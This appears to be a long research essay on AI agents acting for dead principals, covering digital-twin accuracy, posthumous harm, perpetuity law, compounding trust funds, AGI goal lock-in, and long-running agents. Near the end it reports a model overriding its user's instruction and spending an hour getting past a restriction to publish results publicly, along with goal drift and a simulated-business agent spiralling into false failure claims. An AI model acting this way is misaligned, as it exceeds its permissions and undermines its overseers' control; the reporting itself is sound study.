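Researchers often call simulations of particular people digital twins. One set, Twin-2K-500, used people's answers to more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), these twins had an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent, about 88 per cent of what people achieved when they answered the same questions again.

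In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same twins a harder test. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and compared the participants' answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. They also measured how well a language model did with less information.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
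|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close a prediction was to the person's actual answer. Predicting 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Adding hundreds of personal answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. Correlation measures whether predictions are higher for people who give higher answers than others. The personal answers improved the correlation, but it was still weak.

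Peng and his colleagues explain the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Their twins might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each prediction is still one point off. An agent that serves only one person gains little from the right order. It could know that the photographer was stricter than most photographers and still not know whether she would have refused the funeral insurer.

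The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Starke and a colleague had warned that a personalised medical predictor might fall back on the views most common in its training data. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and his colleagues reply that this is a solvable technical problem and that only experiments can show how serious it is. Peng's results suggest that the problem is serious. Peng's team also tried other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version fine-tuned on the survey data, but the average correlation never exceeded 0.232.

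Newer models may make better predictions, but a stronger model doesn't automatically have more information about a particular person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models' predictions of people's answers to personality questionnaires often stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

The errors were also systematic. The answers from Peng's twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A twin of the photographer might likewise underestimate how much she would have minded a company using her portraits to generate artificial faces.

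Some developers build simulations of dead people, sometimes called generative ghosts, that talk to the living. These can imitate a person's voice convincingly without predicting her decisions. Earp and his colleagues mention a language model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, whose answers to new questions were much like his own, but they note that such work tests style and argument, not choices about medical treatment. If the photographer's ghost sounds exactly like her, her relatives may trust its answers about the insurer far more than they should.

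### Averages and individuals

A predictor can be right about a group and wrong about many of its members. Suppose that 70 per cent of portrait photographers would refuse to license a picture for a funeral advertisement. A model that predicts 70 per cent is right about the group. If it has to give one answer for each photographer, it does best by predicting that they would all refuse, which is wrong for the 30 per cent who would agree. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group average, but an agent acting for one person can't rely on that.

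Park's study shows the same gap between predicting groups and predicting individuals. The participants and their simulations also took part in five social science experiments. Four produced the expected effect in the participants, and the same four did so in the simulations. The effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98, a much closer match than the simulations' 69 per cent accuracy on individual survey answers might suggest.

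Even the group result was less exact than 0.98 suggests. In one experiment, the effect on the simulations was nine times as large as the effect on the participants (2.97 against 0.33). The researchers measured effects relative to how much answers vary, so the gap is probably partly due to the simulations being too alike. Peng and his colleagues found less variety among digital twins than among people on 154 of their 164 outcomes. This matters most for a principal with unusual tastes, because the errors make her predicted choices more like everyone else's.

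### Predicting choices in a changed world

Predictions also get worse as the question moves away from the data. People tend to stick with an option that someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng's twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the language model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. The photographer's agent may likewise be good at predicting her view of magazine licences, which people have written about for decades, but poor at predicting her view of something invented after her death.

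None of these studies tested predictions of a person's choices decades after anyone had last heard from them. Earp and his colleagues point out that a predictor can use data from a patient's last few weeks, whereas an advance directive may be many years old. This advantage disappears for a principal who has been dead for twenty years, because her last email is at least that old.

A simple model shows how quickly accuracy could fall. Suppose that an agent predicts the photographer's yes-or-no decisions with accuracy q₀ when she dies, and that each year there is a chance c that events reverse what she would have chosen. If the agent doesn't notice these reversals, its accuracy after t years is

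0.5 + (q₀ − 0.5)(1 − 2c)^t

If q₀ is 80 per cent and c is 3 per cent, accuracy falls to 66 per cent after ten years and 59 per cent after twenty. These figures are invented, and the real rate must depend on the question. Her view of file formats might become irrelevant in five years, while her loyalty to her brother would probably have lasted all her life.

### What a fallible proxy is worth

The off-switch example gives a rough idea of how much predictions like these are worth to an agent. The insurer's licence had a 60 per cent chance of being good. If a proxy judges good and bad licences correctly with the same probability q, following the proxy is worth 10q − 4.

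If the proxy is right 68 per cent of the time, the rate Shalowitz and his colleagues found, the proxy's answer is worth 2.8. The photographer's own answer was worth 6 and acting alone was worth 2, so the proxy recovers only a fifth of what the agent lost when she died. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the payoffs are invented and the 68 per cent comes from questions about life support.

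The proxy is useful only if q is above 0.6. Someone who approved every licence would be right 60 per cent of the time and would add nothing, like the stranger who always says yes to the stroke drug. A second proxy who is also right 68 per cent of the time would raise the value only to about 3.2, even if the two never made mistakes for the same reason. (With two proxies, the agent does best to go ahead unless both object.)

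When a bad licence loses more than a good one gains, the kind of mistake a proxy makes matters as well as the number of mistakes. The table compares proxies who are each right 68 per cent of the time, first with the original payoffs and then with a loss of 30 for a bad licence.

| Whose answer the agent follows | Value if a bad licence costs 10 | Value if a bad licence costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer's | 6 | 6 |
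| A proxy equally good at judging both kinds | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| A proxy who approves every good licence and blocks a fifth of the bad ones | 2.8 | −3.6 |
| A proxy who approves half of the good licences and blocks 95% of the bad ones | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Nobody's (the agent takes its own best option) | 2 | 0 |

If wrongly predicting consent and wrongly predicting refusal are equally harmful, only overall accuracy matters. If wrongly predicting consent is more harmful, the cautious proxy is clearly the best, and the permissive one is worse than having no proxy. Most of the studies above report a single accuracy figure, which isn't enough to choose a predictor for decisions that are hard to reverse. An agent's developers would also need to know how often it predicts refusal when the principal would have refused.

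### A prediction is not consent

Even a perfect prediction of someone's choice may not justify acting on it. A publisher who correctly predicts that a living photographer would license a picture still wrongs her by printing it without asking. A talk at the 2025 conference of the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law made a similar argument about personalised medical predictors, claiming that autonomy is valuable for more than getting people what they prefer. On this view, people exercise autonomy by working out what they want, and a computer can't do that for them.

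*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the claim that others ought to act on the answer. More accurate software helps only to answer the question.

Earp and his colleagues reply that a predictor should be judged against the alternatives. Nobody can get consent from a patient who has permanently lost the capacity to give it, and a relative's guess isn't consent either. If others will guess anyway, a more accurate guess seems to respect the patient more.

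This reply works when the principal can't be reached, but it doesn't justify predicting the answer of someone the agent could ask. It also doesn't give the agent any authority, so the executor still decides how to respond to the insurer's offer and can treat the agent's prediction as evidence.

Some people may also care more about who decides than about the decision itself. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that proxies should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Earlier research found strong support among patients, so a principal may be more willing than her family to rely on software.

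A principal can turn predictions of her choices into consent by approving them while she is still available. Earp and his colleagues discuss a suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve. The photographer's agent could likewise draft answers to a hundred imaginary licensing requests. Once she had corrected and approved them, her answers would become standing instructions, and the agent would no longer need to predict what she would say to similar requests.

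The exercise would also measure how well the agent predicts her in particular, if the agent recorded its guesses before she answered. A hundred requests would give only a rough estimate. If the agent got 68 right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 59 to 77 per cent. In the insurer example, a proxy at the bottom of that range is worth ignoring, while one at the top is worth 3.7. The agent should give its executor this range with any prediction, along with a separate count of how many of her refusals it predicted.

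## How long, and over what, may the dead bind the living?

Instructions that the photographer has checked and approved could direct her agent long after everyone who knew her has died. She will never find out whether anyone followed them, so why should anyone follow them? The answer affects how long the instructions should last and what they may cover.

### Can anyone harm the dead?

Epicurus wrote in a letter that death is nothing to us because "when death is come, we are not". The letter survives in *Vitae philosophorum*, an ancient collection of philosophers' lives. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) explains how his argument about death itself extends to later events. Harm needs someone to suffer it, and after the photographer dies nobody is left to suffer it, so her executor can't hurt her by publishing the diaries she wanted destroyed.

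Epicurus also assumed that only experiences are good or bad for people, which many philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who wants her child to be happy. If the child is happy somewhere far away, the parent has what she wants, even if she never hears about it. Thomas Nagel thought that a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out. If people can be harmed without feeling it, the photographer's inability to experience anything doesn't protect her. However, her case differs from the betrayed man's because she no longer exists.

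In 1984 George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg answered this by placing the harm before death. On their view, publishing the diaries harms the living woman who wanted them destroyed, because it makes it true, while she is alive, that her wish will fail. Heathwood illustrates how this could happen without changing the past by comparing it to a smoker, Mia, who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes again in five years, she makes the announcement false without causing anything to happen in the past. Feinberg had earlier suggested that a dead person's interests outlive her and suffer the harm themselves. He gave this up because it treated them "as if each interest were a little person in its own right".

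Ernest Partridge had attacked that earlier version in 1981. He argued that interests have to matter to someone, and that nothing can alter any moment of a completed life. He accepted the awkward consequence that a distant slander doesn't harm a living person either if it never affects him. But he still thought it wrong to slander the dead or ignore their wills, for reasons to do with the living.

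James Stacey Taylor denies that events after a person's death can harm or wrong her. According to Olick's (2013) review of Taylor's book *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, Taylor believes that a person's well-being depends only on her pleasures and pains. He accepts that later events can change how we describe a dead person, for example when new evidence shows that the person was a murderer. But he thinks that harm has to cause a loss of well-being, and that a cause can't come after its effect. When a dead woman's project fails, Taylor calls this a harm "for" her, since it defeats something she cared about, but not a harm "to" her. Olick suspects that this distinction makes no difference, because people's projects are central to who they are.

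The most detailed recent defence of posthumous harm is David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019), whose argument Timmerman (2022) sets out in a review titled *David Boonin*. In one example, Carol promises to be faithful to Bob but secretly cheats on him, and he never notices any difference. Boonin expects most readers to agree that Carol has harmed Bob, and argues that the best explanation is that she frustrated his desire for a faithful partner. People also have desires about what happens after they die, and others can frustrate those too. The painter Clyfford Still, for instance, wanted all his work to be held by one museum or else seen by nobody. Boonin thinks that selling off his roughly 2,400 pieces around the world would have harmed Still.

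Boonin counts only desires that are relevant to the person's own life. He is responding to an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined hoping that a sick stranger would recover and then never hearing of her again. If she does recover, that doesn't seem to make Parfit's life go better. Boonin's restriction would limit what the dead can have claims over. The photographer's wishes about her portraits would count, but her hope that the town never builds a bypass probably wouldn't.

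Timmerman thinks the argument will mainly persuade people who already share Boonin's judgement about Bob. Another difficulty applies to every dead person's wishes. Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. Nobody would think the son had to go at fifty if he no longer wanted to, and a dead person's desires are also past desires. One reply is that the boy wanted the ride only if he still felt like it at fifty, whereas someone who wants to be cremated doesn't make this conditional on still wanting it when the time comes. But Heathwood points out that even if the boy had insisted on the ride regardless of how he felt later, it would seem silly to hold him to it.

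Heathwood concludes that it is hard to know whether posthumous harm is real. An agent can't wait for philosophers to agree. If there is a fair chance that breaking a dead photographer's instructions wrongs her, the agent has some reason to follow them when doing so places little burden on the living. But this doesn't settle how long the agent should keep following them. On Pitcher's view, breaking her wish harms the photographer as she was when alive, whether it is broken five years after her death or five hundred.

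### What the living gain

Partridge defended wills by arguing that living people benefit from knowing that others will respect their wishes. The photographer can plan for her brother's care and worry less about him because she has seen executors carry out other people's wills. If executors stopped doing this, everyone now making a will would lose that assurance. On this account, the agent should follow her instructions for the sake of living people who are making their own plans.

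This gives a reason for a time limit. The photographer would worry a great deal if she thought her agent would stop paying the carer next year, but she would hardly plan differently if she learned that her instructions would lapse after 100 years instead of 300. So the benefit of enforcing old instructions probably falls with time, while the chance that they get in someone's way rises.

Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, goes further and argues that the dead have no rights at all. He imagines a country where people can leave a vote in their wills that counts in every future election. Hardly anyone would accept this, because the dead don't live with the results and are "perpetually underinformed" about the world they are voting on. Lam thinks the same objections apply to wealth. He also points out that a company's founder can't leave binding orders never to trade with Japan.

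That last comparison is weaker than it looks. A founder can put controlling shares into a trust, as the chocolate maker Milton Hershey did, and the trustees can influence the company for generations. The voting example also concerns power over everyone, whereas the photographer's instructions mostly affect her own pictures and money. But that difference shrinks as the money grows, because a big enough fund also has power over people who never agreed to its terms.

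### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson called it self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it produces. Jefferson argued that when a man dies, his land goes back to society, and his heirs or creditors take it only because society's laws let them.

Thomas Jefferson concluded that one generation can't leave its debts to the next. He imagined that two French kings had borrowed so much from lenders in Genoa that the interest equalled the whole income from French land. The next generation would not have to hand over the country, he argued, because it got its right to the soil from nature and not from its parents. He used a French table of deaths to work out how long a debt could last. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which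 he rounded up to 19 years. He argued that every public debt, law and constitution should expire after that, and that the living could also change the use of land that earlier generations had permanently given to churches, hospitals and colleges.

Jefferson argued that laws should expire even though the living can repeal them, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent repeal. He called a law with an end date "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". This is a good argument for giving an AI agent an end date even if someone has the right to switch it off. Without an end date, that person has to discover that the agent exists, prove their authority, and perhaps overcome resistance from a company that earns fees from running it.

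In February 1790, Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* that the living have a natural right only to the earth in its natural state. "The improvements made by the dead form a charge against the living", who should repay the dead by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. Some debts, such as those taken on to fight off an invasion, also benefit people not yet born. Madison's condition was that the burden should not exceed the benefit.

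Madison also had practical worries. If all laws expired every 19 years, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over what came next. A government might lapse with nothing to replace it. He preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they object. Still, he hoped legislators would keep Jefferson's principle in mind before burdening their successors.

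Madison's argument gives the photographer a better claim over her portraits than a landowner has over a field, because nobody would have the portraits without her. It supports her claim much less if the agent invests the licence fees for two centuries, because most of the fund will by then have come from the work of people born after she died. His worry about gaps also applies to her agent, whose permission could expire before anyone is ready to take over.

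### The rule against perpetuities

English landowners once used the fee tail to keep land in the family. Each holder could use the land but couldn't choose who got it next. Lawyers found ways around this, including a staged lawsuit called a common recovery, which made the holder a full owner. In the late seventeenth century, starting with a case about the Duke of Norfolk's family, judges also began to develop a general limit on how far into the future an owner could control property.

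In its classic form, the rule against perpetuities makes a gift invalid unless the question of who, if anyone, is entitled to it is certain to be settled no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. This period, which lawyers call "lives in being plus 21 years", lets an owner plan for people she knows, and for the next generation until they grow up.

Suppose the photographer leaves her cameras to her brother's first grandchild to reach 25. He is alive and has one daughter, aged ten. A lawyer tests the gift by looking for any sequence of events, however unlikely, that would settle it too late:

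1. The brother has a son a year after the photographer dies.
2. The brother, his daughter and everyone else who was alive at the photographer's death then die.
3. Thirty years later the son has a child, who reaches 25 after another 25 years.

That child would qualify about 55 years after the last of those deaths. Because this is possible, the whole gift fails at once, even if the brother never has a son. If the photographer had instead chosen his first child to reach 21, the gift would be valid. Any child of his must be born or conceived before he dies, so will turn 21 within the period.

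Many places now wait to see whether a gift takes effect in time, instead of striking it down because it might, in some unlikely case, take effect too late. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §36-1A*, in its May 2026 text, follows the American uniform statute, under which a gift is valid if it passes the traditional test or if someone actually becomes entitled within 90 years. England and Wales have used a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts and wills since the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 came into force. New York still measures the period by human lives, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Estates, Powers and Trusts Law*, updated in January 2026. It also bars people from choosing so many lives that it would be unreasonably hard to prove when the last one ended. Without that limit, a will could list several hundred healthy babies and control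 property until 21 years after the last of them died.

The traditional period can already be long. Lam describes the will of the American industrialist Wellington Burt, whose descendants waited 91 years for most of his wealth because the will withheld it until 21 years after the death of his last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime.

Several American states have dropped the limit or stretched it far beyond that. Lam dates the competition between them to 1995, when Delaware repealed the rule for everything except real estate. Alaska followed in 1997. States wanted the business of managing rich families' trusts, and the families wanted to avoid tax each time the money passed to a new generation. Aaron Hall's *Dynasty Trust State Rule Against Perpetuities Exception*, a law firm's guide, lists South Dakota as having no limit and Nevada as allowing 365 years. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His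 Trust Corpus* (2023) compares these perpetual trusts to the old fee tail and calls them a fast-growing and underreported problem. Some state constitutions still forbid perpetuities, so some very long trusts might not survive a challenge.

| Place | Time allowed for a private gift to find its owner |
|---|---|
| New York | Lives in being plus 21 years |
| West Virginia | The same, or 90 years |
| England and Wales | 125 years |
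| Nevada | 365 years |
| South Dakota | No limit |

The rule mostly limits private gifts. A charitable trust can last forever, so the photographer could send her licence income to the library indefinitely, with cy-près available if the library closed. Some trusts are for a purpose that is neither charitable nor for the benefit of any person. Under the Uniform Trust Code, courts normally enforce these for at most 21 years, and English courts refuse to enforce most of them. If the photographer left money only to keep a simulation of herself running, that trust would probably belong in this group.

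### Letting money grow

The London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797 and left most of a fortune of about £600,000 to grow untouched until the last of nine male descendants had died, when it would go to the family. The House of Lords upheld the will in *Thellusson v Woodford* in 1805 because it complied with the rule against perpetuities. But Parliament had already passed an act in 1800 to prevent similar wills, generally limiting the accumulation of income under new wills to 21 years after death.

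The arithmetic explains the alarm. Suppose the photographer leaves $1 million and tells her agent to reinvest everything. At 4 per cent a year after inflation, the fund after t years is worth

$1 million × 1.04^t

This is about $50 million after 100 years and $2.55 billion after 200. Modest deductions make an enormous difference.

| What happens each year | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|
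| The agent reinvests the full 4% | $50.5 million | $2.55 billion |
| Fees take 1 percentage point | $19.2 million | $369 million |
| The agent spends half of the return | $7.2 million | $52.5 million |
| The agent spends the whole return | $1 million | $1 million |

The fund's value grows faster than its share of the economy. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the first fund's share rises about sevenfold in a century and 49-fold in two. If the economy grows by 4 per cent a year, as the fund does, the share doesn't rise.

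In practice, funds have often fallen short of their founders' plans. When the last of Thellusson's nine descendants died in 1856, lawsuits and poor management had consumed most of the growth, and his heirs received little more than he had left. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen at interest for 200 years. He calculated that each fund would finally hold over £4 million, even after each city spent most of its fund halfway through. In 1990 Boston's held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Some borrowers had failed to repay, and the cities had struggled to find the kind of young craftsmen he had in mind.

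In 2009 England abolished the limit on how long most private trusts can accumulate income, but kept one for charities, normally 21 years. American tax law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their investments each year. A foundation that earned 4 per cent after inflation would slowly shrink under this rule, so its founder's influence would fade even if it had no end date.

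### Ending a trust early

The living can sometimes end a trust earlier than its creator intended. In the English case *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man had left stock in trust for Daniel Vautier, who was to receive it with the accumulated dividends at 25. Vautier asked for it at 21, and the court agreed. Nobody else had any claim to it, so making him wait would have served only the dead man's opinion about when he should have it. English courts still let beneficiaries end a trust if they are all adults with mental capacity, together own everything in it, and all agree.

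American courts went the other way. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts father had left his son $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. The son wanted the rest early, and nobody else had a claim to it, but the court refused because the father had been free to attach conditions to his gift. Under the Uniform Trust Code, beneficiaries who all agree can end a trust after the settlor's death only if a court finds that it no longer serves any of the settlor's material purposes. While the settlor is alive, he and the beneficiaries can agree to end it even if it still serves one. A trust therefore becomes harder to end once the settlor dies and can no longer consent.

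The American rule protects a son who would gamble the money away at 22, but it also restricts one whose father wrongly believed he would. For an AI agent paying money to adults, the English rule seems the better default, because it lets the people who live with the instructions revise them. But it wouldn't help with many long-lived trusts. Children and unborn descendants can't agree to a change, although an English court can agree for them if it would benefit them. A charitable trust has no group of owners who could agree to end it.

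### Orders to destroy

A will can also waste property. Louise Johnston, of St Louis, told her executor to demolish her house, sell the land and add the proceeds to the rest of her estate. The house was worth about $40,000. The cleared land would sell for about $5,000 and demolition would cost $4,350, leaving the estate about $650. Her neighbours sued, and in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975) a Missouri appeal court stopped the demolition by two votes to one; the majority could find nobody who would benefit from the demolition.

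The judges also said they would have treated a living owner differently. Someone who knocks down her own house has to pay for it and find somewhere else to live, which discourages most people from doing it on a whim. Johnston gave up nothing, because her heirs would bear the whole loss. The dissenting judge objected that the majority was using a vague public policy to override Johnston's right to dispose of her own property. Johnston may have had a reason that she didn't write down.

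The legal scholar Smolensky notes that courts honour some dead people's requests to destroy property, even when this hurts the living. The case for destroying diaries is stronger than for houses, since burning a diary protects the privacy of the writer and the people she wrote about. An agent told to destroy something valuable should at least require a reason, which is easiest to get while its principal is alive.

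### An agent that doesn't tire

Thellusson's and Franklin's plans fell short mostly because people ran them. Trustees die, lose interest and hire expensive lawyers. A capable AI agent could watch every loan, reinvest every dividend on the day it arrived and charge very little. Its fund would then be closer to the top row of the table than to the second. Human failings have always helped the law's time limits restrain such funds, and without those failings the limits would have to do more to restrain them.

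Some of the traditional reasons for limits apply only weakly to an agent's fund. The fee tail kept land off the market, whereas a trustee with an agent can sell shares at any time and buy others. Lam objects that dynasty trusts hoard capital, but companies can use the money a trust invests in them to build factories and pay staff. The living do lose the power to decide when to spend that money and on what.

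Lam's objection that the dead are uninformed also needs adjusting, because an agent can learn about inventions and laws that its principal never heard of. The agent can then take new facts into account when it follows her instructions, but not how her values would have changed.

AI agents strengthen the worry about the power of the dead. Lam imagines "Maximal Scrooges", who order their money to grow for ever without being paid to anyone. If enough rich people did this, the dead could end up controlling all property. Human trustees would probably give up or steal the money long before then, but a reliable AI agent would carry on. Even if many funds failed, the dead might still control a great deal. If 1,000 people each left $1 million on these terms, and each fund had a 1 per cent chance every year of losing everything, only about 13 per cent of the funds would last 200 years, but together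 those would hold about $340 billion.

The traditional rule also offers a sensible way to limit how long an agent's powers last. Only human lives can measure the period, as an Irish judge held in 1932 in a case about a man's dogs, so an agent couldn't extend it by continuing to run. The photographer might give her agent authority until 21 years after the death of her brother, the person she most wanted to look after. This would be easier to defend than a date 300 years away, when nobody she ever met could need her help. The limit would work only if courts could reach the agent's money, which Hu and Long's design deliberately prevents.

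### Instructions that last for millions of years

A perpetual trust in South Dakota still depends on the state's courts and on people who understand its terms. *AGI and lock-in*, a 2022 report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, could remove this dependence. Its summary concludes that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and to build institutions that would competently pursue them for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

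Their argument starts from the reasons why goals usually change. People die, their values shift, and their successors understand the job differently. An institution run by AI systems could keep exact digital copies of its goals and compare them regularly. Suppose it has three copies, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a year. If it repairs any copy that disagrees with the other two, the goals are lost only when at least two fail in the same year. The chance of this is

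3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies it falls to about 0.001 per cent, low enough that the goals would have roughly a 99 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. More copies in more places would extend this much further and protect against natural disasters.

This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. If all five contain the same misreading of what the founder meant, they will match, and repairs will preserve the mistake. Finnveden and colleagues therefore treat storage as a separate problem from interpreting the goals and from checking that the AI systems are loyal to that interpretation. One possible remedy is to store an AI system that understands the founder's values and consult it about hard cases. If it learns from experience, it may change its mind as a person would. Resetting it after every question would keep its values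 the same, but it could not use what it worked out about one case in the next.

The argument also depends on developers being able to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals, which they can't yet do well, and on the institution being strong enough to resist everyone who would like to change it. The report claims only that this is possible. *What is lock-in*, a later survey of definitions, includes one by Riedel in which a single decision-making body has the highest authority in the world and its values never change. The photographer's agent is far from this, since a court could freeze its account at any time.

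Sceptics may reply that the effects of any decision fade over such long periods, as empires and religions have changed beyond recognition. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that past instability is a poor guide because several developments, including institutions run by AGI, could make the effects of early decisions last. He seems right about the mechanism, since most of the historical examples involve people replacing other people, but his argument doesn't show that rivals would allow such an institution to form.

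If an institution with the power to resist everyone else did form, Jefferson's preference for end dates over repeal would matter more than it did in 1789. His contemporaries could at least vote out a legislature or, as a last resort, overthrow a government. Nobody could repeal this institution's instructions, so its founders, who would have the least reason to want an end date, would have to include one from the beginning.

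## What do AI agents do when nobody corrects them for a long time?

Any plan to preserve a founder's goals for millions of years assumes that an AI agent can keep to a goal. The evidence covers much shorter periods. Some agents now work for weeks without new instructions, and researchers have tested others in simulations of up to a year.

### Agents that keep running

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots. Each has its own cloud computer and keeps working on its owner's projects between conversations. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a dot with no task looks for ways to help, but has read-only access to the owner's apps while it does so. An automatic review checks any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause the agent. When one early tester forgot to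 bill a publication, his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval.

By December, dots were available worldwide on several paid plans and on by default for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Meta had released a rival, Muse, three weeks before dots launched.

If the photographer had a dot, some of the dot's work would stall when she died. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, says that owners must authorise each purchase through ChatGPT's wallet with a check such as a face scan. The dot's research would presumably continue until her subscription ended. It could also keep reading her email and preparing invoices that nobody would approve.

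OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also work alone for long periods. In goal mode, it continues until it meets an objective or uses up its budget of tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode*). WIRED reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was testing a persistent mode, in which Codex would work until the user put it to sleep and could give itself new tasks. According to Vaughan (2026, *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode*), OpenAI had no immediate plans to launch it and had not switched it on by early September.

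*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes the instructions for persistent mode in Codex's public code. They require the agent to record its goal, the latest state of the work, what would count as finished and when it will next check before each sleep. The agent wakes every one to three minutes during active work, and less often when progress is slow. Its permissions stay the same: "Persistence does not broaden that scope." It has to ask before changing anything outside its authority.

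The longer an agent uses an unchanged permission, the more it allows in total. Permission to spend $100 a month adds up to $1,200 over a year and $36,000 over thirty years. The four recorded items also omit when the agent last heard from its user and who could take over, the facts it would need most if the user died.

Persistent mode also instructs the agent to look for useful follow-up work if it wakes and finds no new request. This is sensible when a programmer has gone to lunch, but if she has died, the agent keeps looking for work when a cautious pause would be more suitable. It can't decide for itself to stop a monitoring task either, so it could keep monitoring her website until the money ran out.

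### Tests of goal drift

Researchers call it goal drift when an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by giving language models a goal and then exposing them to competing ones. In some runs the agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to its real one, such as making money so that it could invest in cleaner companies, and the researchers could see whether it kept pursuing money afterwards. They measured how far the agents' behaviour departed from a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

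The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift was worse when the agent had to adapt over a long run and when the researchers applied pressure. The models probably drifted because they copied patterns in their context more as it grew longer. An agent that had bought profitable shares fifty times tended to buy them again because it had been doing so.

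Newer models are better at keeping to their goals under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then pressured them to do something else. Recent models mostly kept to the goal, but when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Resisting pressure and noticing an inherited mistake therefore seem to be separate abilities, and an agent that runs for decades needs both.

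### Simulated businesses

Other researchers have had agents run simulated businesses, where early mistakes can do harm much later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson put language models in charge of a vending machine for about 2,000 messages. The agent ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. The better models usually made a profit, but every model failed badly in some runs.

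The shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't yet, so it couldn't restock the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, emailed an imaginary executive team about a "critical system failure" and announced that it was closing the business. Sending an email didn't close the business, and when the fees continued, the agent complained of unauthorised charges.

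A living owner could have ended this by telling the agent that the delivery would come the next day. The agent had made an ordinary mistake and then interpreted everything else in light of it, though nobody had given it a bad goal or tried to mislead it. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the model's memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

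The model in that run is now old, and later tests are harder. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes several, including its own test with online stores.

| Test | What the agent runs | Length | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | One vending machine | About 2,000 messages | Unpredictable replies from suppliers |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One vending machine | A simulated year | Suppliers who try to exploit the agent |
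| YC-Bench | A start-up company | A simulated year | Clients who follow fixed rules |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online stores | A long run of business decisions | Negotiation, with costs based on real data |

In one version of Vending-Bench 2, several agents compete, each running its own vending machine. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that tests of this kind judge an agent mainly by its accumulated economic results. That is reasonable for a shop, but it is a poor way to judge whether an agent has followed someone's wishes. The photographer's agent, for example, would score well if it earned more every year by licensing her portraits to anyone who asked, even though it would be ignoring her rule about respect.

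### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence from real work. It describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When staff began using the model internally, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught.

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met an obstacle, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, its user told it to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the project's written instructions were to publish them on a public website. The model followed the project's instructions and spent about an hour getting past a restriction in its way. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already used the results.

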